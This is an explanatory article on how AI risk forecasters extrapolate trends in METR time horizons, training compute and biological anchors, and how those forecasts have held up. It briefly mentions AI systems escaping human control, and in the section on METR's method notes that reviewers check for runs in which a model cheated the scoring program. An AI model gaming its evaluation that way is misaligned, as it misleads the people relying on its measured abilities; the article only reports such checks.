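# Why AI risk forecasters keep using simple extrapolation models they distrust

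## What is a simple extrapolation model, and how does it enter forecasts of AI risk?

Forecasters of AI risk try to estimate when AI will be able to cause harm on a very large scale, and how likely that harm is. The harms they consider include engineered pandemics, attacks on infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. None of these has happened on the scale they fear, so they have no past cases to count. Many of them instead take something that has a record, such as the computing power used to train AI systems or the difficulty of the software tasks those systems can finish, and project its past growth into the future. This method is called trend extrapolation, and many of the field's best-known predicted dates are based on it.

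Forecasters who work this way often warn against their own graphs. The most famous graph comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and shows a rise in the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that the best AI can complete. "You should absolutely not tie your life to this graph," a METR researcher told MIT Technology Review for its February 2026 article *This is the most misunderstood graph in AI*, but the same researcher also said, "I bet that this trend is gonna hold." METR seems to have been happy with the article, which its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) highlighted as particularly nuanced. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that the METR trend "has its flaws" but was the best single piece of evidence on when AI will automate coding. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026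 Timelines Update*, were calling their method based on that trend serviceable but with "huge weaknesses".

The researcher's two remarks are consistent, because a trend can be the best guess about the next few years and still be too unreliable to base a career decision on. A short calculation shows how unreliable it is.

### The three parts and the formula

A simple extrapolation model consists of a quantity measured over time, a rate at which it grows, and a threshold that the forecaster thinks matters. It leaves out the causes of the growth, which may include money, researchers, chips and ideas.

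METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) has all three parts. The quantity is the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. One of the paper's thresholds was a project that takes a person a month, which AI systems would reach by the end of the decade if the trend continued.

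The newer method that Lifland and colleagues prefer has the same structure. They start with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, and subtract one to get the gain, since an uplift of one means no speed-up. They estimate how long this gain takes to double, then extrapolate to the uplift they would expect from an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than give it up. The result feeds into a larger model, but this step is a simple extrapolation.

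The date follows from a line of algebra. If a quantity stands at *P* today and multiplies by *g* each year, it stands at *P* × *g*^*t* after *t* years. Set that equal to the threshold, take logarithms, and solve for *t*:

**years to threshold = log(threshold / present value) / log(yearly growth factor)**

Forecasters usually express growth as a doubling time. A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of about 3.3 in a year, and one that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 8. With a doubling time, the formula is the number of doublings still to go multiplied by the length of each.

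The first row below shows how long a hypothetical quantity would take to reach a million, the level at which it matters, if it is 1 today and quadruples every year. Each of the other rows changes one input.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Years to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 4× | 10.0 |
| 2 million | 4× | 10.5 |
| 10 million | 4× | 11.6 |
| 1 million | 3× | 12.6 |
| 1 million | 2× | 19.9 |
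| 1 million | 10× | 6.0 |

In this example, getting the threshold wrong by a factor of ten moves the forecast date by 1.7 years, whether the gap is a thousandfold or a trillionfold. Mistaking fourfold annual growth for twofold moves it by ten years. An error in the growth rate multiplies the entire wait, so its effect increases with the size of the gap.

In METR's 2025 post, changing which years to fit moved the forecast date for month-long tasks more than a tenfold error in all its measurements would. METR estimated that such an error would move the date by only about two years (ten is 3.3 doublings, at seven months each). Fitting the line to the data from 2024 and 2025 alone, when progress was faster, brought the date forward by about two and a half years. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data in November and found that the doubling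 time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, while a plausible systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

This is why forecasters can worry so little about individual points on the graph. In January, METR (2026) published a note on the limitations of its original paper, written by one of the paper's main authors. The note gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. Its author thought the most important numbers were the slope of the long-run trend and the date when the trend reaches one working month (167 hours), which the note put at 2030.

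A vague threshold becomes harder to tolerate, though, as horizons approach it. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers from early 2026, starts from a best horizon of 12 hours and gives 2028 for week-long tasks, 2029 for month-long ones and 2031 for year-long ones. Those dates follow from a seven-month doubling time if a week means 168 clock hours. Counting working hours instead, as METR does, brings each date forward by more than a year. The fourfold ambiguity in the word "month" mattered little when horizons were a few minutes long, but it is a large part of the forecast now that only a handful of doublings remain.

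The threshold also matters again when nobody knows it even roughly. In the invented example, a millionfold uncertainty about the threshold makes the forecast date uncertain by ten years, which is as long as the original wait. Estimates that start from the human brain have a similar problem.

The formula also uses a constant growth rate. If each doubling takes less time than the last, growth is superexponential and the model needs another parameter for the acceleration, but there is very little data for estimating it. According to the January note, this parameter alone can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050 in the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group to which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead belong.

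### Logarithmic scales, compute and benchmarks

Most of these forecasts appear as straight lines on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Anything that grows by a constant factor each year forms a straight line on this scale. The line's slope shows the growth rate, and anyone can extend it with a ruler. The scale also makes large deviations look small, so a system at twice the level the trend predicts sits only slightly above the line.

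The oldest of the popular quantities to extrapolate is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. It is measured in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Raw compute doesn't account for algorithmic progress, in which researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Forecasters therefore often use effective compute, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as training compute multiplied by the gain from such innovations. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, the same amount of training compute counts as twice as much effective compute.

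The other common source is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score AI systems. Benchmarks are poorly suited to long trend lines because they saturate, meaning that new models soon do so well that the scores no longer separate one model from the next. Researchers then have to move to a harder benchmark whose scores they can't compare with the old ones, as *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains. METR's time horizon addressed this by using the time tasks take people to put easy and hard ones on a single scale, but that delayed the problem for only about a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post from March 2026, counted 19 software tasks in the test suite that would take a person more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, according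 to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in the second half of the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Forecasters build three families of model from these materials. Compute trend lines extend the growth in training compute to estimate when it will reach a level the forecaster considers significant. Biological anchors base that level on something in nature, such as the processing done by a human brain, and estimate when anyone could afford to train an AI on that scale. Benchmark extrapolation extends the trend in benchmark scores, or in a measure built from them such as the time horizon.

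The model produces a timeline, a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level. A careful timeline spreads probability over a range of years, which forecasters do by using ranges instead of single values for the inputs. Timelines are easy to compare wrongly because the level differs between forecasts. Some forecasters mean an automated coder, while others mean transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. A person can expect these two to arrive a decade apart without contradiction.

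### Who makes the forecasts, and for whom

Only a few groups do most of this work. METR measures time horizons. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tracks compute and many other benchmarks, and its *METR Time Horizons* page takes its numbers directly from METR's analysis. The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, regularly publishes timelines based on such data. Funders have also had their own forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote the main biological anchors report at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, made the case for the report to general readers. These people read one another's drafts and use one another's data, so agreement between their dates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasters would be.

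The expected date of transformative AI helps funders and researchers decide what to work on. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, described hundreds of pages of technical reports as "focused almost entirely on forecasting one number", the year it arrives, and argued that the sooner that might be, the more important it is to think now about how to make it go well. A research programme that needs fifteen years to produce results is worth funding if the date is 2055 and close to worthless if it is 2029. Individuals make the same calculation when they choose between a long doctorate and a job they can start next month, and the METR researcher presumably had people like these in mind.

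Lawmakers hear more about the slope of AI progress than about forecast dates. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate hearing on AI regulation that the most important thing for people to understand about AI is how fast it is moving (TIME, 2023). The 2026 explainer for policymakers similarly advises watching the steepness of METR's curve more than its latest point. The *International AI Safety Report*, a broad survey of the science that many governments read, also uses METR's chart as a key reference.

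Anthropic has gone further and written a growth rate into its safety policy. According to Cotra, the company meets a threshold in the policy if its AI capabilities advance, or look set to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. After reading METR's outside assessment of the company, Cotra thought it already had. Cotra's "naive extrapolation", which assumes that the acceleration keeps compounding, gives superintelligence within a year.

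The same assessment led the AI Futures Project to shorten its timelines. In August, Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it likely to arrive during 2027. They had kept the same definition of the milestone but had new evidence about the rate, and the date moved earlier, as the formula would predict.

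### Why a date is not a risk

These dates are estimates of when AI systems will be able to do something, not probabilities of catastrophe. The risk also depends on whether those systems behave as their makers intend, who gets hold of them, and what defences are in place by then. Two people can therefore both expect such systems in 2030, while one puts the chance of disaster at 1% and the other at 50%.

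The arrival date affects the risk because an earlier date leaves less time to prepare. Suppose, to invent numbers again, that dangerously capable AI is certain to come eventually, and that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if it comes within five years but 10% if it comes later, after more time for safety research and laws. Someone who gives early arrival a 30% chance should put the total risk at 13%. Doubling the chance of early arrival to 60% raises the total only to 16%. If the extra years wouldn't make AI any safer, an earlier date brings the risk forward but doesn't increase it. Much of the argument over timelines is about how much those years would reduce the risk.

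People can also change when a milestone arrives. The November forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was made "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If the forecast alarmed governments enough to cause such a slowdown, 2027 might pass without the milestone, and nobody could tell from that whether the extrapolation had been sound.

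## How do biological anchors turn compute trends into a date, and has the date held up?

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) produced probably the most influential date drawn from trends in computing power, 2050. It estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, and when somebody could afford that much. Few forecasters would defend 2050 now, and Cotra abandoned it within two years. But several steps that seemed doubtful at the time have held up well, and the best-documented error was in a part of the model that most critics overlooked.

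### How much compute would it take?

Nobody knew in 2020 how much compute a transformative model would need, so Cotra estimated how much computation nature had used to produce intelligence. The main reference point was the human brain, which Cotra took to perform about 10^15 FLOP per second. Cotra allowed an artificial system ten times as much because its design would probably be less efficient. Based on the neural networks of the time, a model of that size would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), slightly fewer than the number of synapses in a brain.

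Training costs far more than running the finished model, because the model has to work through a huge number of examples. Cotra estimated the total as

**training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α**

where *F* is the FLOP that the model performs per second of experience, *P* is the number of parameters, and *K* × *P*^*α* is the number of examples it needs. Cotra put *K* at about 1,700 and *α* at about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

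The remaining term, *H*, is the effective horizon length. Epoch AI describes it as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change to the system has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word of a text finds out at once, while one that is learning to run a research project might have to wait months. (Despite the similar name, this is not METR's time horizon.)

If the effective horizon is about nine hours, the formula multiplies 10^16 FLOP per second by 32,000 seconds and by 6.5 × 10^14 examples, which comes to 2 × 10^35 FLOP. Cotra combined probability distributions instead of single values and got a lower median, 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

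Cotra was less sure of *H* than of anything else in the model, and thought any value from one second to several years was plausible. The argument for years is based on how slowly neural networks learn. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in almost every job that involves language. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as fast as people do. Cotra attributed people's ability to do this to natural selection, which tuned their brains over many generations, so it might take something like a generation of experience to tell a good learner from a slightly worse one.

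A model could also get feedback much sooner by imitating people, learning from human ratings of each small step, or building long plans out of short pieces of reasoning it had practised separately. Cotra divided the range of horizons into short, medium and long, and treated each as a separate anchor.

Three more anchors use other quantities from biology. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied the brain's 10^15 FLOP per second by the billion seconds in a person's first 32 years, then multiplied the result by 1,000, mainly because AI systems already needed far more data than a child does. The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. For the evolution anchor, Cotra added up the computation in every nervous system since the first neurons, about 10^25 FLOP per second for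 10^16 seconds. The 10^25 figure is an estimate for nematodes and assumes about 10^21 of these tiny worms, each performing 10,000 FLOP per second.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation up to age 32, raised a thousandfold | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
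| Genome | Brain-sized computation, genome-sized parameter count | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | n/a | 10% |

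The multiplication above puts the lifetime anchor at 10^27 FLOP, but Cotra raised its median to 10^28 by discounting requirements that companies could already meet. The largest training run of 2019, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If that much compute, or even a few hundred times more, were enough, some company would probably have built transformative AI already. Cotra therefore ruled out values below 10^23 and gave less weight to those up to 10^27.

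Cotra chose the weights using her own judgement and expected other people to choose differently. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* pointed out that the distribution produced by combining the anchors covers more than 20 orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

### When could somebody afford it?

According to Karnofsky, training a brain-sized model on the hardest tasks would have cost something like a million trillion dollars in 2021, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra expected training to become affordable as compute got cheaper, companies spent more, and better algorithms reduced the compute required.

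Hadshar lists Cotra's assumptions in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. From 2025, the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double about every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, a ceiling Cotra took from the Manhattan and Apollo projects. Algorithmic progress would halve the compute required every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Cotra also thought that, for the medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms could reduce the compute required by no more than a thousandfold this century.

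A simplified calculation for that anchor, with all uncertainty left out, shows how the trends produce a date. It starts from Cotra's estimate that a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020.

| Year | Largest budget | FLOP per dollar | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^33 |
| 2035 | $16 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 1 × 10^29 | 2 × 10^32 |
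| 2045 | $256 billion | 1 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 |

The budget is enough to buy the required compute in about 2045. With every anchor and its uncertainty included, Cotra's best-guess inputs gave an 8% chance that somebody could afford the compute by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Somebody would still have to build the model. Cotra's overall median for transformative AI was 2050.

### The dates move earlier

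In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) brought the median forward to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. Cotra had lowered the bar for what would count as transformative, had become more optimistic about training with short horizons, and had found recent progress surprisingly fast.

In 2023, the researcher Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to let AI speed up its own development, which the original model leaves out. In Davidson's version, AI systems take over a growing share of economic tasks, including research on chips and algorithms, and their usefulness attracts more investment. Both effects make effective compute grow faster, which lets AI take over more tasks. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) reported that Davidson expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value,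 and AI that could do all of them. Letting AI speed up its own development moved the model's median from 2053 to 2043.

Davidson's 2043 and Cotra's 2040 are close, but the two estimates are less independent than they seem. Alexander also reported that Cotra revised her estimate partly because she had read Davidson's model.

### Growth in training compute

The growth rates in these models are easier to check than the anchors, since anyone can compare them with later data. But even the past rates were uncertain when Cotra wrote. According to CSET's *AI and Compute*, the compute in the largest training runs doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with the improvement in chips, and then every 3.4 months from 2012 to 2018. The billion-dollar training run that Cotra projected for 2025 was consistent with that faster trend. Later analyses with more data found much slower growth. The director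 of Epoch AI told Fortune (2024) that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

Doubling every 3.4 months instead of every six makes a large difference within a few years. Starting from AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP in 2019, six years of doubling every six months gives about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, while doubling every 3.4 months gives more than 2 × 10^29. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have used more than 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. So the six-month trend did well, while a forecaster who trusted the 3.4-month trend from the 2018 analysis would have overestimated compute by a factor of several hundred or more.

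Most of the growth has come from companies spending more, which can't go on indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of training runs roughly tripled each year from 2009 to 2022, and a later Epoch AI analysis of 45 leading models put the growth at 2.4-fold a year. Lennart Heim, who studies compute governance, warned in 2023 that the hardware for a single new frontier model could in theory cost more than US GDP by around the mid-2030s.

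Cotra's spending forecast has held up fairly well. GPT-3 cost less than $5 million in 2020, and Hadshar, in *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4 cost $50 million in 2022. If that cost had then grown 2.4-fold a year, it would have reached about $700 million in 2025, compared with Cotra's forecast of $1 billion.

### Where the forecast went wrong

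In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's model with data that Epoch AI had collected since 2020. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, argued that most of the audit applied to Cotra as well. (Alexander's summary has five anchors and gives 10^45 FLOP for evolution, where Cotra's report has six anchors and 10^41.)

According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold, which matches their forecast for effective compute only by coincidence. Better algorithms made each operation about three times as productive every year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected algorithms to contribute only about 30% a year.

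Alexander estimates that transformative AI looked about twelve orders of magnitude away in 2020. The formula from the previous section gives the time needed to cover that distance at each growth rate, including the rates that result from correcting only one of the two errors. The expected 2.8-fold growth in physical compute is the combined 3.6 divided by 1.3.

| Growth in physical compute | Growth from algorithms | Combined growth per year | Years for 12 orders of magnitude |
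|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8× (expected) | 1.3× (expected) | 3.6× | 21.6 |
| 3.6× (observed) | 1.3× (expected) | 4.7× | 17.9 |
| 2.8× (expected) | 3.0× (observed) | 8.3× | 13.0 |
| 3.6× (observed) | 3.0× (observed) | 10.7× | 11.7 |

Counting from 2020, the date moves from about 2042 to about 2032, and correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone accounts for most of the change. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because she expected growth to slow. The halving and doubling times listed earlier imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year from 2025, and less once spending or algorithms reached their limits.

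The estimate for algorithms came mainly from one study, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown on the efficiency of neural networks. They trained six image classifiers released between 2012 and 2019 until each did as well as AlexNet, the classifier that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and recorded how much compute that took. The best classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months.

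Cotra then assumed a slower rate for transformative tasks, because researchers couldn't aim at them directly as they had at image classification, a narrow task with a clear score. Alexander says later research pointed the other way. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task and researchers had already found most of the big savings on it, while the hardest tasks still had plenty of room for improvement. A 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, which Hadshar cites, found that the compute requirement halved every nine months. Epoch AI's threefold annual gain is equivalent to halving it about every seven and a half months.

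Cotra's adjustment contributed less to the error than the study it started from. The study's 16-month halving time is equivalent to growth of about 1.7-fold a year, and using it unchanged would have closed a little under a third of the gap between 1.3 and 3.0 on a logarithmic scale. Cotra had acknowledged doing "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and spending less time on this than on any other main component.

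Alexander's explanation in the retrospective, that Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model and got 2030, is perhaps too simple, because Crox changed the compute requirement as well as the growth rates. The new growth rates alone moved the full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034 in Crox's version of the model. Crox also judged that AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which implied that full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 FLOP instead of the original 10^36. This change alone gave 2032, a bigger shift than the growth rates had produced. Crox's date of 2030 combines both changes and allows for growth slowing down.

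Years before, Kokotajlo had made a similar point in a comment on Hadshar's post, writing that the compute requirement was by far the most important input and the most subjective. Replacing only Cotra's distribution for it with a more reasonable one, Kokotajlo wrote, gave a median of around 2030. By the simplified calculation above, that would take a median requirement of roughly 10^29 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the medium-horizon anchor. Cotra's move to 2040 was also based partly on a lower bar and shorter horizons, both of which reduce the compute requirement.

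There are at least two ways to repair the model, and they lead to about the same date. One is to raise the growth rate, because growth was faster than Cotra expected. The other is to lower the compute requirement, which may have been much too high, though nobody can measure it until a transformative model exists. If both corrections are right, the model should give a date even earlier than 2030. Crox's corrected model gave late 2028 before allowing for slower growth.

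The year 2050 is a long way off, and Alexander's evidence that Cotra's date was wrong is largely that other forecasters now give earlier ones. Some of them use updated versions of the same model. The error in the forecast's growth rate is a stronger reason to think the date was too late, because it shows up in data on AI systems that companies have already built.

### The critics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked this approach in 2021. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, paraphrased him as arguing that people keep deriving dates from biology and "It's never worked," and that two years before the end of the world, somebody will publish another such estimate putting human-level AI 30 years away.

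One of the earlier attempts Yudkowsky had in mind was by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs about 10^13 operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by 2010. Japan's Earth Simulator passed that speed in 2002, so the hardware forecast was, if anything, too cautious. But it led to nothing like a human mind. Matching the brain's speed did not give anyone a way to train the machine. Cotra's formula deals with this by counting the compute needed for training, which is many orders of magnitude more than the compute needed for a second of thought.

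Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, made a comparable forecast in 1999. He put the brain at about 2 × 10^16 operations per second, expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020, and expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. Computers at that price were still far too slow in 2020. But forecasters in this field now expect human-level AI closer to 2029 than to 2050, which counts against Yudkowsky's "never". It does little to support the method, though, because a date can look good even when the estimate behind it was poor.

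Yudkowsky also argued that a new paradigm would make the calculation obsolete, because researchers would find a way of building AI too different from existing methods to be treated as a gain in efficiency. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would have decades to find something better, so the true date was probably earlier. In February 2026, Alexander judged that no such shift had happened. The closest candidate was the 2024 arrival of models that spend extra compute reasoning before they answer. They put a kink in METR's time horizon trend, but Alexander thought it was too small to explain much of the error. Yudkowsky was therefore right that 2050 was too late, but existing methods brought the date forward rather than a new paradigm. There is still little evidence on whether the brain is a useful guide at all, because only the lowest anchor has had any kind of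 test.

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, made the narrower criticism that the report was very long and looked complicated, but its answer depended on one or two parameters, above all whether compute would keep getting cheaper. If prices fall for enough years, even the compute required by the evolution anchor becomes affordable. Nostalgebraist added, almost in passing, that the forecast for algorithms relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things".

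Alexander thinks nostalgebraist was right in principle but picked the wrong parameter, because the price of compute has behaved roughly as expected and the remark about algorithms turned out to be the important one. Other people's attempts to use the model also support the principle. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose participants included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years and the price of compute to halve every 4.1 years. Hadshar found that using those values with Cotra's original anchors moved the median to about 2090. Kokotajlo's preferred requirement moves it to about 2030, so the same model structure can give medians about 60 years apart.

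Smaller corrections made much less difference. Hadshar's own best guesses, which had algorithms improving faster than Cotra assumed but spending growing more slowly, gave a 53% chance by 2050, against Cotra's 46%. These differences partly cancelled out, but Alexander notes that the actual errors in Cotra's assumptions all went in the same direction.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the criticism that has held up best. He argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave the compute requirement a very wide distribution but used fixed values for the main trends, such as the speed of algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data.

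Because the trends were fixed, the model could produce early dates only from a low compute requirement, and it gave just an 8% chance of arrival by 2030. Letting the growth rate vary would have widened the distribution in both directions. For example, if effective compute might grow anywhere from 2.5-fold to 10-fold a year, growing by twelve orders of magnitude would take between 12 and 30 years. According to Karnofsky, the report said it was more likely to be too aggressive about the next few years than too conservative, but so far it has been too conservative.

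### Did averaging over the anchors work?

Alexander thinks some of the anchors now look silly and finds the medium-horizon anchor the most plausible. The extreme anchors cancel out and leave that one near the middle, so removing all the others barely changes the result. Alexander writes that this may be how such a model is supposed to work, or it may have been luck.

The weights suggest that the central estimate came from Cotra's judgement that the medium horizon was the most likely and that errors on each side were about equally likely. The three anchors below the medium-horizon one have a combined weight of 35%. The two above it, together with the 10% for "none of these", also come to 35%. With equal weight on either side, the median was bound to fall near the middle of the medium-horizon anchor, whatever the other numbers were. The other anchors widened the distribution, but moving the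 evolution anchor from 10^41 to 10^45 would hardly have affected the median.

It is harder to say whether that judgement was good. Alexander supports it with METR's results, which show AI moving from tasks that take people seconds to tasks that take hours, and concludes that they rule out the horizon of seconds. But METR measures the length of the tasks that AI can finish, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each piece of feedback in training. A model could learn from very short horizons and still do long tasks. Cotra had listed this as a possibility in 2020 and thought it more likely by 2022. If the short-horizon anchor is right, the centre of the distribution was about 3.5 orders of magnitude too high.

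An error of that size moves the date by about six years at the growth rates Cotra expected, but by only a little over three at the rates observed since. This smaller effect is the strongest support for Alexander's view that the choice of anchor didn't matter much. Grok-3's 10^26 FLOP, adjusted for nearly five years of threefold annual algorithmic progress, was equivalent to about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020 terms, slightly above the lifetime anchor. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year from there, it would pass the short-horizon median in late 2027, the medium-horizon median in 2031 and the long-horizon median in 2034. Ten orders of magnitude of disagreement about the brain would change the date by less than a decade, as long as companies could keep paying for the growth.

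Karnofsky defended biological anchors as a way to bound timelines rather than pinpoint them. To pinpoint them, forecasters have since looked for a threshold they can check against existing AI systems. The AI Futures Project still calculates how much effective compute a future AI will need, but it now bases the figure for an automated coder on METR's time horizons instead of biology.

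## What do METR's time horizons and other benchmark trends measure?

Time horizons have a clear advantage over biological anchors, because anyone can give an existing AI system a task and see whether it succeeds. Ordinary benchmarks share this advantage, but most make poor trend lines because their scores are percentages. If the best model scores 40% one year and 70% the next, a straight line puts the score at 100% a year later and 130% the year after that. A curve that levels off at 100% avoids impossible scores, but it can only predict when models will reach the top of the benchmark, not when they will manage anything harder.

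Percentages also distort the pace of progress. Suppose all the questions on a benchmark are equally hard, and models' odds of answering correctly grow 2.7-fold every year. Their yearly scores would be roughly 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, and 95%. Progress would seem to be speeding up in the fourth year and stalling by the seventh, even though the odds grew at the same rate throughout.

METR's scale of human working time has no such ceiling, but somebody has to find out how long each task takes.

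### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR posts its results on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which also describes the procedure METR used until autumn 2026. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. For each task, it then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.

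Next, METR connects an AI model to software that lets it use tools, and runs it on every task, usually six to eight times. Reviewers check for runs in which the model cheated the scoring program. METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, slightly simplified, the curve is

**log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂(*t*)**

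where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the task's length in human time. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. The number *a* shows how good the model is, and *b* shows how much its log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At *p* = 0.5 the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is *t* = 2^(*a*/*b*).

For an invented model with *a* = 6 and *b* = 0.75, and with *t* in minutes, the formula gives these results:

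| Task length | Log odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 16 minutes | 3.0 | 95% |
| 64 minutes | 1.5 | 82% |
| 256 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 1,024 minutes | −1.5 | 18% |

The model's 50% horizon is 256 minutes, or about 4 hours 16 minutes. Its 80% horizon is much shorter, at 71 minutes.

Suppose a later model has the same *b* but an *a* of 6.75. Its 50% horizon is 2^9 minutes, twice as long as the earlier model's. As long as *b* stays the same, every doubling of the horizon adds the same amount to *a*, so exponential growth in the horizon and straight-line growth in *a* describe the same progress.

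The four hours in a four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

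Many jobs require a success rate far above 50%, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon with the tasks it has. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January note on the method's limitations, estimates that this would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if mistakes in the instructions made 2% of them impossible, no model could reach 99%.

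### How the trend has changed

The original analysis of March 2025 used 170 tasks and gave the doubling time of about seven months that made the graph famous. In January 2026, METR released a revised suite of 228 tasks, with 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time depends on which suite and which years go into the fit:

| Models included | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
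|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two columns agree in the top row partly because METR couldn't rerun the oldest models and used their old results in both. For models since 2023, the new suite made progress look about 20% faster. It lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thought this was probably because the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

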